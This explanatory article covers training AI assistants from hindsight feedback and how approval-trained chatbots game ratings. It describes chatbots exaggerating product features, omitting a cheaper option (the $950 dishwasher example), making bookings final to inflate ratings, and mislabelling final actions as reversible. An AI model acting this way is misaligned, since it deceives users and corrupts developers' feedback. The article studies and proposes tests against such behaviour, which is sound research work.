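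Asking everyone whether to keep or reverse their choice measures reversals better than counting clicks on a button. In the shop experiment by Liang and colleagues, every buyer learned whether the product met their requirement and then decided whether to keep or return it. The experiment's objective measure is less useful for hotels because it includes only the price and whether the product meets the requirement. A cheap non-refundable room would score higher than a slightly more expensive refundable one, because the measure leaves out the right to cancel.

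### Simulated hindsight

Liang and colleagues developed reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, which trains a model on judgements made after a simulated outcome instead of waiting for a real one. A simulated customer questions a chatbot and decides what to buy. A language model then simulates what happens next, such as the customer discovering that the television doesn't have 8K resolution. After seeing the outcome, the simulated customer says which of two chatbots gave the better service. The researchers collected 11,000 of these comparisons for each of three tasks (shopping, choosing a restaurant and choosing an online course) and trained small models on most of them.

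The method works because what the chatbot says doesn't affect the simulated outcome. Exaggerating a television's features may impress a customer who has to guess, but it can't raise the television's resolution. For the same reason, the simulator doesn't have to be very accurate. When Liang and colleagues replaced the large model that simulated outcomes with the small chatbot model itself, training still produced a positive average benefit.

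In one set of shopping simulations, a model trained on immediate judgements received an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers' objective benefit averaged −0.71. A model trained on simulated hindsight received a lower rating, 0.41, but its customers' benefit averaged 0.18. In the shop experiment with real people, the regret rate was 23% for the chatbot trained on hindsight and 64% for the one trained on immediate judgements, based on whether buyers chose to keep or return the product.

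In a simulation by Liang and colleagues, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. A chatbot trained on hindsight recommended one for $950 and called it the only option that met the requirement, although another with adjustable racks cost $770. The customer bought the recommended dishwasher and saw no reason to complain, because the simulation revealed only how the purchased product turned out. The chatbot could therefore close off a better alternative by not mentioning it. Liang and colleagues also tested a version that reveals the full set of outcomes, which should help but requires knowing about products the customer never bought.

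### What later feedback corrects and what it adds

A rating given before the outcome reflects the benefit *b* plus the user's error *e* in predicting it. A rating given afterwards no longer contains that error, but may contain the finality effect *f*:

early rating = *b* + *e*

late rating = *b* + *f*

Later feedback is more accurate when the prediction error is larger than the finality effect. In the shop, average ratings of the misleading chatbot fell by 1.09 points once people knew the outcome. A finality effect of *d* = 0.4 would have raised ratings by roughly half a point on that scale, so the later ratings would probably have been more accurate even if nobody could return anything. Ratings of the chatbot trained on hindsight hardly changed. For a chatbot like that, waiting corrects almost no error, so any finality effect would account for most of the remaining bias.

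As in the shop experiment, a company can ask for ratings after people have learned more about their choice but while they can still reverse it, so that finality doesn't affect the ratings. A travel company can't let people return a holiday they have already taken, but before the cancellation deadline it could show them recent photographs and guest reviews and then ask for a rating.

Simulation has a similar advantage, since a simulated customer isn't really stuck with anything. But a language model has learned from human writing and might imitate people who rationalize. A developer could check by running the same simulated stay twice, keeping everything the customer learns the same and changing only whether the booking is refundable. If the ratings differ, the simulation has its own finality effect. No one seems to have published such a test.

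*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) trains a model using hindsight from real conversations. The model reconsiders its earlier reply after reading the user's next message, such as "I said YES or NO only", and training makes the parts that now look mistaken less likely. A traveller who believes a booking is final has little reason to ask for a quieter room, so closing off the alternative could remove a correction from the training data even if the traveller likes the room no more than before.

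### A procedure for developers

A developer could combine these methods to check whether an assistant earns approval by making outcomes final. Evidence supports only parts of this procedure.

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Flag actions that are hard to undo | Tested at scale, but of uncertain accuracy |
| Measure the finality effect with a randomized test | Tested with posters, not with assistants |
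| Exclude or discount approval gathered after flagged actions | Proposal |
| Compare that approval with what users wanted beforehand | Proposal |
| Audit whether training raises the share of final actions | Proposal |

Flagging irreversible actions is feasible at large scale. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to classify 998,481 actions by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. About 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Privacy rules prevented the researchers from inspecting the underlying data, and they could not always tell real actions from simulated ones. They also had to judge each action separately, so they could miss a series of reversible bookings that together make a trip expensive to change.

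Developers can't rely on the labels that come with agents' tools. Waghmare and Sufi converted labels such as "read-only" and "destructive" into levels of reversibility, and the results differed from their own draft ratings for 118 of 481 tools. The labels couldn't express "reversible for a fee", which describes many hotel bookings. *POLAR* uses a graded score instead. If a perfect undo scores 1 and cancelling involves a loss weighted at 0.2, the booking scores 0.8. An action with an outside effect that nobody can reverse scores 0.

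A list of the assistant's actions won't include a deadline it let pass or a refundable rate it never mentioned. To find these, the developer would have to compare what the assistant offered with what was available. The assistant in training also shouldn't flag which actions are final, because it could earn more reward by describing final actions as reversible.

The simplest way to handle approval gathered after a flagged action is to leave it out of training. But the developer then learns nothing from users about some of the actions that matter most, so staff should still read the complaints. Alternatively, the developer can subtract an estimate of the finality effect from the rating. In the hotel example, the non-refundable room scored 7.5 and the better, refundable room scored 7, so any estimate above 0.5 would restore the right order. A developer who counts contentment as a benefit should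 subtract less. An average estimate will also be wrong for many individuals.

Before booking, the assistant could ask whether the traveller would rather save £12 or keep the right to cancel. The developer could then look for bookings that went against the answer but still received high ratings. A high rating might mean the hotel was better than the traveller expected, but such surprises should be about as common with refundable rooms. If ratings exceed expectations mainly for non-refundable rooms, finality is a plausible reason. This comparison is weaker than a randomized test because different people book the two kinds of room.

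For the final step, the developer could give the assistant the same set of tasks before and after training, each with a reversible and a final option, and count how often it chooses the final one. By Lehr's approximation, which also works for percentages, detecting a rise from 30% to 35% takes about 1,400 tasks for each version of the assistant. Real traffic would be harder to interpret, because people's requests change. The longest uninterrupted runs of Anthropic's coding agent nearly doubled in about three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45. An assistant that takes on bigger jobs may take more final actions without having learned to prefer them. Zhai and colleagues' reversibility ratio, which depends on the tools a task requires and is known before the agent starts, could help a developer compare similar tasks.

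A rise in final bookings could come from late ratings, meaning those gathered after final actions, or from the assistant learning in training that many travellers prefer to save money. To test whether the late ratings contribute, the developer could train one copy of the assistant on all the data and a second copy without those ratings. To control for the amount of data, a third copy could train without an equal number of randomly chosen ratings. If the first and third copies book more final rooms than the second for travellers who had asked to keep the right to cancel, the late ratings are the likely cause.
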